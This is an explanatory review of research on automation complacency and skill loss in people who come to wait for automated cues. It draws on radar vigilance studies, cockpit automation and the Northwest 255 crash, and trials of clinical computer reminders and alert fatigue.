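# Automation complacency and loss of skill: what studies show about people who wait to be prompted

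## What it means to wait for a prompt, and how it is measured

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than is needed to notice its failures. It can set in when a machine reliably flags whatever needs attention. Researchers have looked for it among radar operators, airline crews, doctors and drivers, and more recently among people who work with AI assistants.

A clerk in a benefits office, for example, works through a shared queue of claims, and software notifies her whenever a claim nears its deadline. She answers every notification within minutes. Before the software arrived, she read the whole queue each morning, but she has stopped because the notifications have always flagged every approaching deadline. Then someone enters the wrong date for a claim, so the software sends no notification and the deadline passes.

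Her manager could explain the lapse in several ways. She may have lost only the habit of looking, and would have spotted the claim at once if she had opened the queue. She may have opened it but no longer been able to tell from the claim itself that something was wrong. Or her whole way of working may have changed, so that she starts nothing until a notification arrives. She misses the deadline in each case, so it is easy to mistake evidence for one explanation for evidence of another. The glossary in a 2022 report on AI bias by NIST, the US standards institute, has a single entry for automation complacency that covers both over-reliance on automated systems and the weakening of skills through that reliance. An engineers' list from 1997, reproduced in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), has separate entries for failing to notice changes, trusting the computer too much, losing track of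 the situation and the decay of manual skill.

### The terms

An *automated cue* is any signal from a machine that something needs attention or action, such as an alarm, a reminder, a marker on a scan, a notification or a suggestion. A *self-initiated action* is a check, decision or task that a person starts without such a cue, as the clerk did when she used to read the queue each morning. People who wait for a prompt still respond to cues but have largely stopped acting without them.

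Behaviour therapists call an extreme form of this "prompt dependency". Weyman, Imler and Kelly (2024), in *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior*, describe it as a state in which correct responses consistently follow a prompt. In their example, a person should flip the light switch because the room is dark, but does so in response to a therapist saying "Turn on the light". They write about people with developmental disabilities, and the term is not a diagnosis for office workers, but it helps describe how the clerk has changed. She used to start work on a claim because its deadline was near, and now she starts only when she gets the notification.

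*Vigilance* is sustained attention to rare, unpredictable events, as when a guard watches security screens for intruders. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in vigilance with time on watch. A guard who spots an intruder in the first hour but misses one in the fourth may be showing the decrement, which can occur without automation.

Definitions of complacency vary. Gawron quotes the one used by the ASRS, an American aviation reporting system, which describes self-satisfaction that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This is a state of mind, which nobody can count. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that presents a questionnaire on the subject, gives a definition closer to behaviour, in which a person monitors an automated system less often than some norm requires and performs worse as a result. Under this definition, a missed failure proves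 complacency only if someone can say how much checking the job called for. If the software misses one claim a year, a clerk who reads the queue once a week may be checking often enough, in which case a claim that lapses between two readings is bad luck.

Mosier and colleagues define *automation bias* as using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). It produces two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no cue, as with the lapsed claim. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong cue. For example, the software marks an honest claim as fraudulent, and the clerk rejects it even though the papers on her desk show that it is sound. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses "omission" differently, for a failure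 to act on an *accurate* signal, which is close to the opposite.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of related phenomena in which attention plays the central part, because other tasks compete for it. The two overlap in *silent failures*, in which a person relies on a machine that fails to give a cue it should have given.

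The remaining terms are about skill. *Deskilling* is the decline of a skill through lack of use, as when the clerk who could once work out a deadline from the rules no longer can. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill in the first place, as when a colleague who joined after the software was introduced never learned the rules because the software applied them throughout the training period. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. *AI In Dental Education*, which takes its terms from an article in *Nature Medicine*, adds *mis-skilling*, the learning of faulty reasoning from a machine's uncorrected mistakes. A mid-career worker may also keep the skills she has but stop improving. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss of opportunities to learn "upskilling inhibition".

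### Four measurements and an invented example

The evidence comes from four measurements of how well people perform: with a working cue, when the cue fails silently, unaided after a period with the machine, and without ever having had it. The first three are far more informative with a baseline from before the machine arrived. Suppose the clerk's job is to find faulty claims, and the software flags most of them. All numbers in this example are invented.

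| Condition | Faulty claims found, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Unaided, before the software arrives (baseline) | 80 |
| With a working cue | 95 |
| At a silent failure | 50 |
| Unaided, after months with the software | 70 |
| Colleagues who never had the software, after the same months | 88 |

The rise from 80 to 95 is the benefit of the software. It contains no information about complacency or about skill.

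When the software fails silently, she finds 50 in 100, down from 80 before it was introduced. With the software off, she now finds 70. The 20-point difference between 70 and 50 is a cleaner sign of complacency than the full 30-point drop, because in both conditions her current ability is the same and the claims carry no flag. Only her belief that the software is checking them differs. The other 10 points, from 80 to 70, may reflect deskilling.

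This arithmetic holds only if the claims are equally hard in every condition, and often they are not. Software tends to miss awkward cases, which people also find difficult. If the clerk would catch only 50 in 100 of those claims with the software switched off, the 20-point difference comes from the difficulty of the claims, not from complacency. Researchers can control for this by withholding cues at random from claims that the software did catch, or by giving the same claims to people who know they have no aid.

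Overall results can completely hide the problem. Say the software flags 900 of every 1,000 faulty claims. The clerk finds 855 of those and 50 of the remaining 100, which makes 905, against 800 without any help. Her office is better off, but 50 of the 95 claims she misses are among the 100 that the software didn't flag. If *m* is the share of faulty claims that the software misses, the clerk finds 95(1 − *m*) + 50*m* in every 100, which drops below her old 80 only when *m* exceeds one third. An employer who watches the total would see nothing wrong until then. The total also doesn't show what she could do alone, which is why Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, wants any evaluation of clinical AI to include later tests with the AI switched off.

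These scores count only faulty claims, so they miss commission errors, which a researcher can study only by including some wrong flags. They also record what the clerk found but not what led her to look. Two clerks might each score 50 at silent failures, one by opening every file and overlooking half the faults, the other by opening half the files and catching every fault in them. Only the second has stopped checking, and a researcher would need a log of opened files to see this.

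Weyman and colleagues handle the same difficulty by counting responses before a prompt as independent and responses after one as prompted. In one of their conditions, the therapist waits without giving any prompt. The office equivalent would be to count how often the clerk opens the queue before any notification arrives, or to switch notifications off for a day. Even then, a clerk who fully meant to look could miss a check through a lapse of prospective memory (remembering to carry out an intended action at the right moment).

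### The person's own past, or people who never had the aid

The clerk's colleagues in the last row of the table also began at 80. They spent the same months finding faulty claims by themselves, and practice raised their score to 88. The clerk is 10 points below her own starting score and 18 below their new score. Of those 18 points, 10 are skill she lost and 8 are improvement she would probably have made with the same practice.

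For other people the two comparisons can point in opposite directions. A trainee starts at 40, spends her first months with the software, and scores 50 when it is switched off. A before-and-after study would count that as a success. But if trainees without the software reach 75 in the same time, she has missed most of what those months should have taught her. Detecting never-skilling therefore requires a never-aided group. Comparison with that group alone cannot establish deskilling, because the clerk's 18-point gap would be the same if her score had not changed and her colleagues' had risen to 98.

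Two papers appear to disagree about how easy deskilling is to see. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls it the most visible of the skill harms, because earlier assessments had shown the competence that is now missing. Natali and colleagues describe it as gradual, often imperceptible and hard to measure. Both can be right, because the decline is visible to anyone who has an earlier unaided score and repeats the test under the same conditions, but an organisation that records only aided results has no unaided scores to compare.

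The never-aided group also has to resemble the aided one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, tests people without aid before and after a phase in which they may ask for AI help, and compares those who asked with those who did not. People who ask may differ from the start, in ability or patience. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, instead assigned people to the two groups at random, which evens out such differences on average. The groups can still stop being comparable if researchers later drop weak performers based on scores that one group earned with the AI's help. An unaided test at the start avoids this problem, and Liu and colleagues added one in their second experiment.

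### Surprise, low effort or lost skill

If the clerk's only unaided score is the 70 from a morning when the software went down, that score might have several explanations.

Someone who loses an AI assistant may be thrown by the changed screen and the loss of her routine, and could spend half an hour finding her way around. Liu and colleagues removed their AI assistant without warning, so in the second experiment they gave the never-aided group a sidebar of solutions those participants had already seen, and removed it at the same moment. Both groups then faced the same change on the screen, though losing a source of answers is surely more disruptive than losing a page of old ones.

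She may not have tried hard, perhaps because she expected the software back by lunchtime. To separate effort from ability, Liu and colleagues gave participants a button for skipping a problem and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. They interpreted a skip as a decision not to engage, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since people also skip problems they know they cannot solve.

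A clinician who is used to being prompted may reason differently even though her knowledge is intact. Greengrass gives the example of a clinician used to step-by-step prompts from an AI. When the prompts are gone, she still reasons one step at a time and doesn't plan ahead.

The skill may also have declined, though psychologists have long warned against concluding this from a single score. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes learning, the relatively permanent change that supports later use, from performance, the temporary ups and downs that an observer can see during practice or just after it. In the paper's example, a newcomer to a city learns the route to work by taking the bus every day, but nobody can tell until she has to drive. Fatigue can also lower a score while learning continues.

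Retesting can separate these explanations. If the clerk scores 80 again the next day, with notice and a familiar screen, her first score was low mostly because she was surprised. If a bonus for every fault found brings her back to 80, the cause was mostly low effort. Her never-aided colleagues should get the same bonus, because money may raise their scores too. If she stays at 70 through repeated tests with good rewards, lost skill becomes the likely explanation, and the next step is to measure how fast the skill returns. Soderstrom and Bjork recount that early learning theorists took the speed of relearning as a sign of how much durable learning remained. A clerk who recovers in an afternoon what took her a year to learn had kept most of it, while a colleague who never learned the rules will need about a year. Each unaided test also gives the clerk a little practice, so a long series of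 tests partly restores the skill whose loss it is meant to measure.

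## Radar operators and airline crews, 1948 to 1990: relying on the warning

The first careful measurements of people watching for rare events involved no automated cue. During the Second World War, British aircraft used radar to search for submarines, and the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long operators could watch a screen before they began to miss faint echoes. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory task that reproduced the tedium of the job but few of its other features. He published the results in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*.

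An observer sat alone in front of a blank white dial, watching a black pointer that jumped once a second and took 100 jumps to complete the circle. When the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, the observer had to press a key. Each half-hour contained about 1,800 movements and only 12 double jumps, at irregular intervals of between 45 seconds and ten minutes. The session lasted two hours.

Observers caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second. The rate then barely changed, ending near 72%. The decline largely disappeared when Mackworth told observers after each signal whether they had caught it, so tired eyes are an unlikely explanation.

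Nobody in this experiment had an alarm to rely on, so the misses came from the vigilance decrement alone, not from complacency. Anyone who later finds people missing a machine's failures towards the end of a long session has to allow for that decrement.

### Machines that fly and machines that watch

Results like Mackworth's gave engineers a reason to have machines do the monitoring. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a paper for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) describe the temptation to "automate human error out of the system" and doubt that it can be done. They also doubt that studies of dial-watching reveal enough about cockpits, where monitoring involves thought. In their example, an aircraft 100 miles from its destination is flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, so it needs 50 gallons but has only 40. A pilot can look at the fuel gauge and still miss the problem, because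 no single instrument displays it.

The paper's most useful idea is its distinction between automated control and automated monitoring. An autopilot is automated control because it flies the aircraft while the pilot monitors it. An alarm is automated monitoring because it alerts the pilot to mistakes in flying or setting up the aircraft. An aircraft can have a lot of one and little of the other. Pilots who rely too much on automated control stop watching the autopilot, while those who rely too much on automated monitoring stop checking their own work.

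An Eastern Airlines L-1011 crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972. The crew had put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they dealt with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. The captain and first officer took out the bulb and had trouble putting it back. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. The cockpit recorder picked up a chime warning that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude, but the crew never noticed the descent. They had stopped watching the autopilot, but they were not waiting for an alarm either, since they did not respond when it came.

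Wiener and Curry also quote a letter from a flight training manager that is probably the earliest description in this literature of people who wait to be prompted. The manager had noticed automation's "tendency to breed inactivity or complacency". He saw it when good, conscientious first officers, whom he considered above average, returned to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline doubled their training time on the route.

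The letter is only suggestive, because it gives no counts and does not compare these men with first officers who had come from simpler aircraft. They were also learning to command, which largely means initiating action, and an instructor might find any beginner at it passive. Wiener and Curry treat the letter as evidence of a change in attitude, separate from the loss of manual skill that other instructors had reported to them. They knew of no accident that investigators had attributed to lost flying skill, and researchers did not measure such losses closely until much later. Wiener and Curry had also noticed that many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, so the inactivity was not universal.

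Wiener and Curry (1980) suspected that moderately reliable machines were the most dangerous. They reasoned that pilots expect trouble from a bad machine and seldom meet it with an excellent one, but a fairly good one seems reliable and then fails. Wiener (1985), in *Cockpit Automation*, put more of the blame on high reliability, arguing that the equipment was so dependable that a pilot's ability to monitor it was questionable. Neither paper tested these ideas, and controlled experiments on missed failures came only in the 1990s.

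### Primary-backup inversion

One research question in the 1980 paper is when crews come to rely on a warning as the primary device instead of the backup, and whether that is sound practice. In November 1987, a professor of management sciences at the University of Miami testified at a public hearing on an airliner crash in Detroit that researchers called this habit "primary backup inversion". Human vigilance, which should come first, becomes the backup to the machine that was supposed to support it. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, recorded his testimony in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988).

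The report doesn't name the professor or whoever coined the phrase. The professor was almost certainly Earl Wiener, who worked in that field at that university. He described six lines of defence against human error to the hearing, and Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, also has a section on lines of defence. In the testimony, the crew's own vigilance is the first line, a colleague who spots the mistake is the second and the cockpit instruments are the third. Warning devices are the fourth, so a crew that waits for the warning has skipped the first three. The last two are people outside the aircraft and machines that correct the error themselves.

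The professor's example was the altitude alert. Before a climb or descent, the crew enters the altitude at which the aircraft should level off, and the device sounds when the aircraft is 700 feet from it. Almost every airline required the pilot who was not flying to call out earlier, with 1,000 feet to go. According to the professor, that pilot typically waited for the alert and then said "a thousand to go".

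The 300-foot error makes this example useful because an observer with an altimeter can tell whether the pilot called unprompted, at 1,000 feet, or in response to the automated alert, at 700. Behaviour therapists make the same distinction when they count responses before and after a prompt. The professor offered no such count, only his account of what one sees in cockpits. A late call also doesn't prove that the pilot had stopped watching. He may have followed the altimeter all the way up and fallen into the habit of speaking when the alert sounded. One way to test this would be to silence the alert without telling him and see whether he still called.

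### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had by then explained why the inversion should worry designers. Her short 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, draws on existing research rather than a new experiment, and on the example of industrial plants, where operators already supervised automatic processes from control rooms.

She argues that designers automate people's work because they regard people as unreliable, but they can automate only what somebody knows how to specify in advance. The operator is left with the tasks that were too awkward or unusual to specify, which nobody would have designed as a job. In most plants, this means watching that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

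Drawing on Mackworth's work, Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm does not solve this problem, because someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working, which is the same task with even rarer events. If the computer was installed because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator also has no good way to check its decisions as it makes them.

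Taking over is harder still, because manual skill fades without use and the operator gets little practice while the machine runs normally. Operators have to step in when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running did. An operator who has been controlling the process by hand also knows its present state and where it is heading, while one who has just taken over has to work this out during an emergency. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would never have. In the terms used here, she predicted deskilling for the first generation and never-skilling for the next. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, whose operators hardly ever need to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

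The argument assumes that routine work keeps people fit for the rare hard case, which Bainbridge made plausible but did not measure. If an hour in a simulator does as much good as months of routine work, the only remaining problem is paying for simulator time. She favoured simulators and regular spells of manual control, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

She also did not show that automation makes a system more dangerous overall, and the record of cockpit alarms suggests that it often makes systems safer. Wiener and Curry credit the ground proximity warning, which Congress made compulsory in 1974, with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain, despite false alarms that pilots hated. Such a device can still leave crews less prepared to act when it gives no warning.

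### Northwest 255

The professor came to Detroit because a cockpit warning had not sounded. On the evening of 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255, a DC-9-82 bound for Phoenix, tried to take off with its flaps and slats retracted, the movable surfaces at the back and front edges of the wing that let an aircraft fly at low speed. The aircraft stayed in the air for 14 seconds, hit a light pole beyond the runway and broke up on a road. Of the 155 people on board, only a four-year-old girl survived, and two people on the ground died.

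The aircraft had a warning for this mistake. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains in *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, N312RC* that a horn and a recorded voice should have sounded once the aircraft was on the ground, a throttle had moved through a third of its travel, and the flap lever did not match the setting that the crew had entered in a small computer. The crew had entered the right setting, 11 degrees, but had not moved the lever.

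The NTSB reconstructed how this happened from the cockpit recording and the flight data. Airline procedure let the first officer extend the flaps on his own, without telling the captain, once the aircraft was clear of the parking ramp. But the wind had shifted and the tower had changed runways, so around then he was listening to a new airport information broadcast. Then the captain asked whether they could use the newly assigned runway, the shortest of the three, and the first officer had to look up the weight limits. The captain missed a turn, and ground control gave them a new route. By then, they had taxied well past the point where the first officer always set the flaps.

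The taxi checklist was meant to catch such a lapse. Its first item was the flaps, and both pilots had to check the setting and say it aloud. The captain was supposed to call for the list, and the first officer was supposed to ask if he didn't, but neither did so. Until December 1986, the checklist for the last moments before takeoff had also included the flaps, but the airline had removed that item, so no later checklist covered them.

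At 8:44 pm the engines went to takeoff power, but the warning horn stayed silent because one of the warning unit's power supplies had lost power. Investigators traced the interruption to a single circuit breaker but could not establish whether someone had pulled it, it had tripped, or it had looked closed without conducting current. The unit's fault light responded only to internal faults, not to a loss of incoming power, so it did not alert the crew that the warning wasn't working.

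The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist and listed the warning system's lack of power as a contributing factor. It also considered whether the pilots had relied on the alarm to remind them to set the flaps, and found no indication that they had.

Northwest pilots testified that some crews on this type of aircraft pushed a throttle forward while taxiing to see whether the warning sounded, and took silence to mean that the aircraft was ready. A supervising pilot had recommended the check. The habit began with a sensible worry that the trim, a control setting, could be slightly wrong without looking wrong and would then set off the horn on the runway. But the warning would also be silent if it had failed. The testimony is better evidence of inversion than anything known about flight 255 itself, because it describes pilots who deliberately tested for the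 warning and acted on the result. Even so, they used it to check the aircraft after they believed they had finished setting it up.

The NTSB preferred to explain the lapse by habit and distraction. Most checklists used on the ground have a natural cue, such as the cabin door closing, the last engine starting or the runway coming up ahead. The taxi checklist was the only one without a cue, and crews could start it at any time after the aircraft began moving. They usually finished it within a minute or two, so pilots who were far along the taxiway would tend to assume that it was done. A few busy minutes were enough to make a crew forget it. This failure of prospective memory could have happened in an aircraft with no takeoff warning.

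The horn's silence probably did harm later. The NTSB reasoned that when no horn sounded at full power, the pilots became more confident that the flaps were out. When the stall warning went off just after liftoff, they probably thought they had met one of the dangerous wind shifts they had been hearing about all evening. So they may have relied on the horn for reassurance without ever having waited for it to prompt them.

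John Lauber, a board member who signed the report, gave a similar account the following year in *Human Performance And Aviation Safety* (Lauber, 1989). He said the crew had been distracted at critical moments, partly by their own conversation about other things. He contrasted this with a DC-10 of the Scandinavian airline SAS that ran off the end of a New York runway in 1984, after its crew had let the automatic throttle hold a speed far above the correct one. In that case the board did cite "overreliance on automation", for the first time as far as he knew. The board had thus already been willing to make this finding before the Detroit case, where it saw no grounds for it.

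### What an omitted checklist can prove

The Detroit crew seems to have been loose with procedure in general, so the skipped flap check may not mean that the alarm had made them careless. If they had been leaving the flaps to the alarm, they should have been careful about tasks that no alarm covered, but the NTSB lists several lapses in those too. The weather radar was still on near the gate after the previous landing. The first officer changed radio frequency only after ground control asked a second time. The thrust computer was in the wrong mode, which kept the automatic throttle from engaging at first. The captain had also not called for the after-start or before-takeoff checklists.

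Two similar accidents complicate the picture because the crews recited the correct flap setting without verifying it. At Dallas in August 1988, the crew of Delta flight 1141, a Boeing 727, read out the flaps item, and the first officer gave the correct response although nobody had extended the flaps. The takeoff warning failed and 14 people died. Investigators blamed poor cockpit discipline and also cited the failed warning. At Madrid in August 2008, the captain of Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82, cut a checklist short before its flaps item, and the first officer later recited the expected setting without checking it. Again no warning sounded, and 154 people died. The Spanish investigators concluded that the crew had missed several opportunities to notice the error. A pilot who says "flaps" and hears the right number believes he has made the check, so he is not skipping it to wait for a horn.

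Researchers who rode in the cockpit observer's seat at a major American airline around 1990 found that crews that had not crashed also made such perfunctory checks. Some pilots called out several items at once and got the answers back the same way. Others ran the list from memory, or replied without looking at the switch. The researchers also interviewed crews from seven airlines and searched accident and incident files, but they did not set out to estimate how common any of this was. Their observations make it harder to infer from a missed check that a crew was relying on an alarm, because repetition is enough to explain the miss. A pilot who has found the flaps in the right place many times can start to see what he expects, whether or not there is an alarm to warn him.

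This evidence does not rule out that the alarms made crews check less carefully. A backup could make people a little less careful everywhere, and a cockpit recorder would not reveal it. Accident files are also poor evidence, because they include flights on which the crew forgot the flaps and the warning failed, but not those on which the horn alerted a forgetful crew in time or a crew with a broken horn set the flaps as usual. Testing whether a takeoff warning makes pilots forget more often would require comparing how often similar crews forget the flaps with and without the warning.

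## Doctors and computer reminders, from 1976

In *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, the physician Clement McDonald (1976) tested whether a computer could catch what doctors overlook in an outpatient clinic. He wrote 390 protocols, or rules drawn from the medical literature, and ran them on an early computerised record system. If a patient was taking a diuretic, for example, the computer prompted the doctor to check the patient's blood potassium. Tang, in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* (1999), explains that the reminders came on paper, in a report and on the visit form. Some reminders were to ask about a symptom or order a test, and others were to start or change a treatment.

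Nine physicians took part. One group received reminders for about two months while the other worked without them, and then the groups swapped. McDonald checked the forms from each visit to see what the doctors had done. They acted on 51% of 327 events with reminders and 22% of 385 events without them. The doctors' experience made no significant difference.

The swap also gives some idea of what happens when reminders stop. Some of the doctors did their two months without reminders before receiving any, while the rest did theirs straight after two months with them. Without reminders, the second group should have acted more often than the first if the earlier reminders had taught them what to look for, and less often if they had learned to wait for prompts. McDonald found no significant effect of order, so there was no clear sign that having had reminders made these doctors better or worse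 at acting unprompted.

A trial with nine physicians can rule out very little, however. If doctors' individual rates without reminders had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a figure invented for illustration), the averages for a group of four and a group of five would have to differ by about 16 points to reach statistical significance. Even if reminders had halved unprompted action, from 29% to 15%, the trial could easily have missed it. Some doctors may also have learned from the reminders while others came to rely on them, leaving the average unchanged. Two months is also a short time for a habit to form or a skill to fade.

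### Lapses that training did not correct

McDonald concluded that the doctors had mostly overlooked things they meant to do. Tang summarized the cause as human frailty, "not ignorance or greed". A later experiment fits this reading, because the reminders evidently worked without teaching the doctors much. In *Physician response to computer reminders*, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980) added references to relevant medical articles to some reminders and kept copies of the articles close at hand. The reminders again raised the rate at which doctors acted, but the references did not raise it significantly further or get doctors to read the articles.

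The best evidence came from a two-year randomised trial with 1,490 rules and 12,467 patients, reported in *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984). The 61 residents (doctors in specialist training) who received reminders acted on 49% of the indications that the computer found, while the 54 without reminders acted on 29%. The residents' stated intentions predicted their actions only in the group that received reminders.

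We would expect that if the lapses were failures of prospective memory. The residents without reminders also had intentions, but these had little bearing on what they did in a busy clinic. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because finding a relationship in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. Still, another lecture seems unlikely to have helped doctors who already meant to do the right thing.

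These gains are large enough to outweigh a good deal of dependence on the reminders. Even if the residents with reminders had never acted without one, they would have done better than their colleagues unless the computer missed more than about 40% of the indications, since 49% of the remaining 60% is roughly 29%. The gains also lasted beyond a few months. *Effects of computer reminders for influenza vaccination on morbidity during influenza epidemics* (McDonald, Hui and Tierney, 1992) reports a three-year trial in which doctors with reminders vaccinated eligible patients twice as often as doctors without them.

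### Reminders for half the patients

None of these trials tested silent failures, because the doctors without reminders were not relying on a computer that had failed to prompt them. *The Effect Of Microcomputer-Generated Reminders On Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Chambers, Balaban and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial that did, at a family practice in Philadelphia in the autumn of 1987. The researchers randomly assigned 32 doctors to receive printed reminders for all of their eligible patients, none of them, or a randomly chosen half.

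| Doctors' reminders | Patients | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| For every eligible patient | 271 | 51% |
| For half, reminder printed | 72 | 38% |
| For half, no reminder printed | 74 | 20% |
| For no patients | 218 | 30% |

Doctors who saw reminders for only some of their patients vaccinated 20% of the patients without one, while doctors who never saw reminders vaccinated 30%. Reminders were assigned at random, so patients without one should have been no harder to spot. Chambers and colleagues suspected that the doctors had come to depend on the reminders. Counting patients with and without reminders, these doctors vaccinated 42 of 146, or 29%, so a system that covered half the patients brought no visible benefit overall.

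This is the closest any of these trials comes to showing doctors who wait to be prompted, but the evidence is weak. The 20% represents 15 patients. The paper's very small p-value comes from a test across all four rows of the table. In a comparison of only the 20% and the 30%, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, even before accounting for the many patients who shared a doctor.

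The doctors with half the reminders also did worse when a reminder was printed, vaccinating 38% of those patients against 51% for doctors who always had reminders. Dependence on reminders does not readily explain this difference. With only about ten doctors in each group, this group may have been less keen on vaccinating, which would account for both shortfalls. Individual doctors did vary. Chambers and colleagues excluded from these figures one doctor who had no reminders, because he vaccinated 75% of his eligible patients. He had reached 61% the year before, when none of his colleagues had reached 30%.

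A repeat with several hundred doctors would settle the matter, but the finding seems to have discouraged at least one research team from trying. *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback* (2019) cites the Philadelphia trial as a sign that doctors may take a missing reminder to mean that a patient needs nothing. Its researchers decided against any design that would give a clinician reminders for some patients but not others. That is a reasonable way to protect a trial of whether reminders work, but it removes the one condition in which such omission errors would show up.

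### Too many alerts

Reminders can also fail because doctors stop responding to them. In *Improving residents' compliance with standards of ambulatory care*, Demakis, Beauchamp and colleagues (2000) followed 275 residents at 12 US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres for 17 months. The computer reminded about half of the residents of 13 standards of care. By their last visit, 58.8% of patients whose residents got reminders had received all the care the standards called for, compared with 53.5% of the other patients. At individual visits, residents gave the care that was due 17.9% of the time with reminders and 12.2% without.

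The benefit shrank over the 17 months even though the reminders stayed on. Residents who received reminders may have paid less attention to them over time, or residents without reminders may have caught up. The result doesn't show what residents would have done after losing the reminders, because nobody took them away.

People who work with medical software usually call the first of these "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) investigated its causes using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians also received around 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted well under 1%.

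Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders they had already seen that year for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. The researchers did not find that clinicians generally tired of a reminder over time, but they could follow only six new ones. Only the flu vaccination reminder had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, probably because patients seen late in the season had often had the vaccine elsewhere.

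This study was observational, so some of the pattern might arise because sicker patients set off more reminders. It also does not overturn the Veterans Affairs result, since six reminders are few and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to another kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But it suggests that the volume and repetition of alerts matter more than how long they have been in use. Clinicians can follow narrower alerts much more often. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support*, a study of alerts about unnecessary blood tests in a Canadian province, found that clinicians followed them 99% of the time.

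Alert fatigue is easy to confuse with waiting for a prompt, because either can lead to a missed test. A doctor with alert fatigue sees the potassium reminder and dismisses it, while a doctor who waits for prompts would order the test when reminded but does not think of it otherwise. The remedies can also conflict. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted to receive alerts in batches or turn some off. Fewer alerts should make each one easier to notice, but they also leave doctors with more to remember on their own.

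Researchers know far more about alert fatigue, partly because the software records every alert a doctor dismisses but not the times a doctor fails to think of something.

### Having to ask

One way to spare doctors unwanted alerts is to let them ask for advice when they want it. *A Randomized Trial of the Effectiveness of On-demand versus Computer-triggered Drug Decision* (Tamblyn, Huang and colleagues, 2008) compared this with automatic alerts among 28 primary care doctors in Montreal. The doctors wrote prescriptions on handheld computers with software that could detect excessive doses, clashes with other drugs or diseases, and similar problems. Half of the doctors received alerts automatically, while the other half had to tap "drug review" to see any. Both groups could choose how serious a problem had to be before the software would show it.

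Over six months, the doctors who had to request alerts saw 41 of the 4,445 problems that the software detected in their patients, or 0.9%. Those with automatic alerts saw 668 of 6,505, or 10.3%. Most of the unseen problems fell below the chosen level of seriousness or arose when the doctor was not using the system. That left 601 problems that the on-request group could have seen by tapping the button, and they saw about 7% of them. After the same exclusions, the doctors with automatic alerts saw every remaining problem.

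When doctors did ask, they changed the prescription for 31 of the 41 problems. Doctors with automatic alerts changed it for only 81 of 668. They usually dismissed the rest because they judged the benefit greater than the risk, already knew of the interaction or thought it unimportant. Even so, automatic alerts led to changes for 12% of the problems within reach, compared with 5% when doctors had to ask.

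Neither arrangement helped patients much overall, which is unsurprising because doctors in the two groups together changed prescriptions for only about 1% of the problems detected. By the end, the share of patients with at least one prescribing problem did not differ significantly between the groups, although patients whose doctors had automatic alerts were less likely to be taking two drugs of the same class.

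A doctor has to ask for an on-demand review, and one who has forgotten about an interaction has no reason to ask. Tamblyn and colleagues write that on-demand systems provide "no safety net for forgetting". They also cite earlier work in which even doctors who were confident of spotting relevant drug problems correctly identified only 51% of them.

The low rate of asking does not show that alerts had made these doctors passive. All 28 had already used the prescribing system for a year, so the trial had no new users to compare them with. The doctors who had to ask had also used the system less before the trial, writing about 16 electronic prescriptions per 100 visits in the previous year, against 29 in the other group. The trial does show that help on request reached few of the cases in which the software had something to flag.

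### When the reminders stop

Few researchers have switched off clinical reminders after long use and measured what doctors did next. Psychologists have withdrawn reminders in laboratory tasks, but recent clinical studies mostly measure how doctors respond while the alerts are on. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, for example, reports a pilot trial from August 2022 to April 2023 in which clinicians changed a prescription for a blood thinner in 34% of the 243 encounters with an alert. That figure doesn't show how they would prescribe if the alerts stopped.

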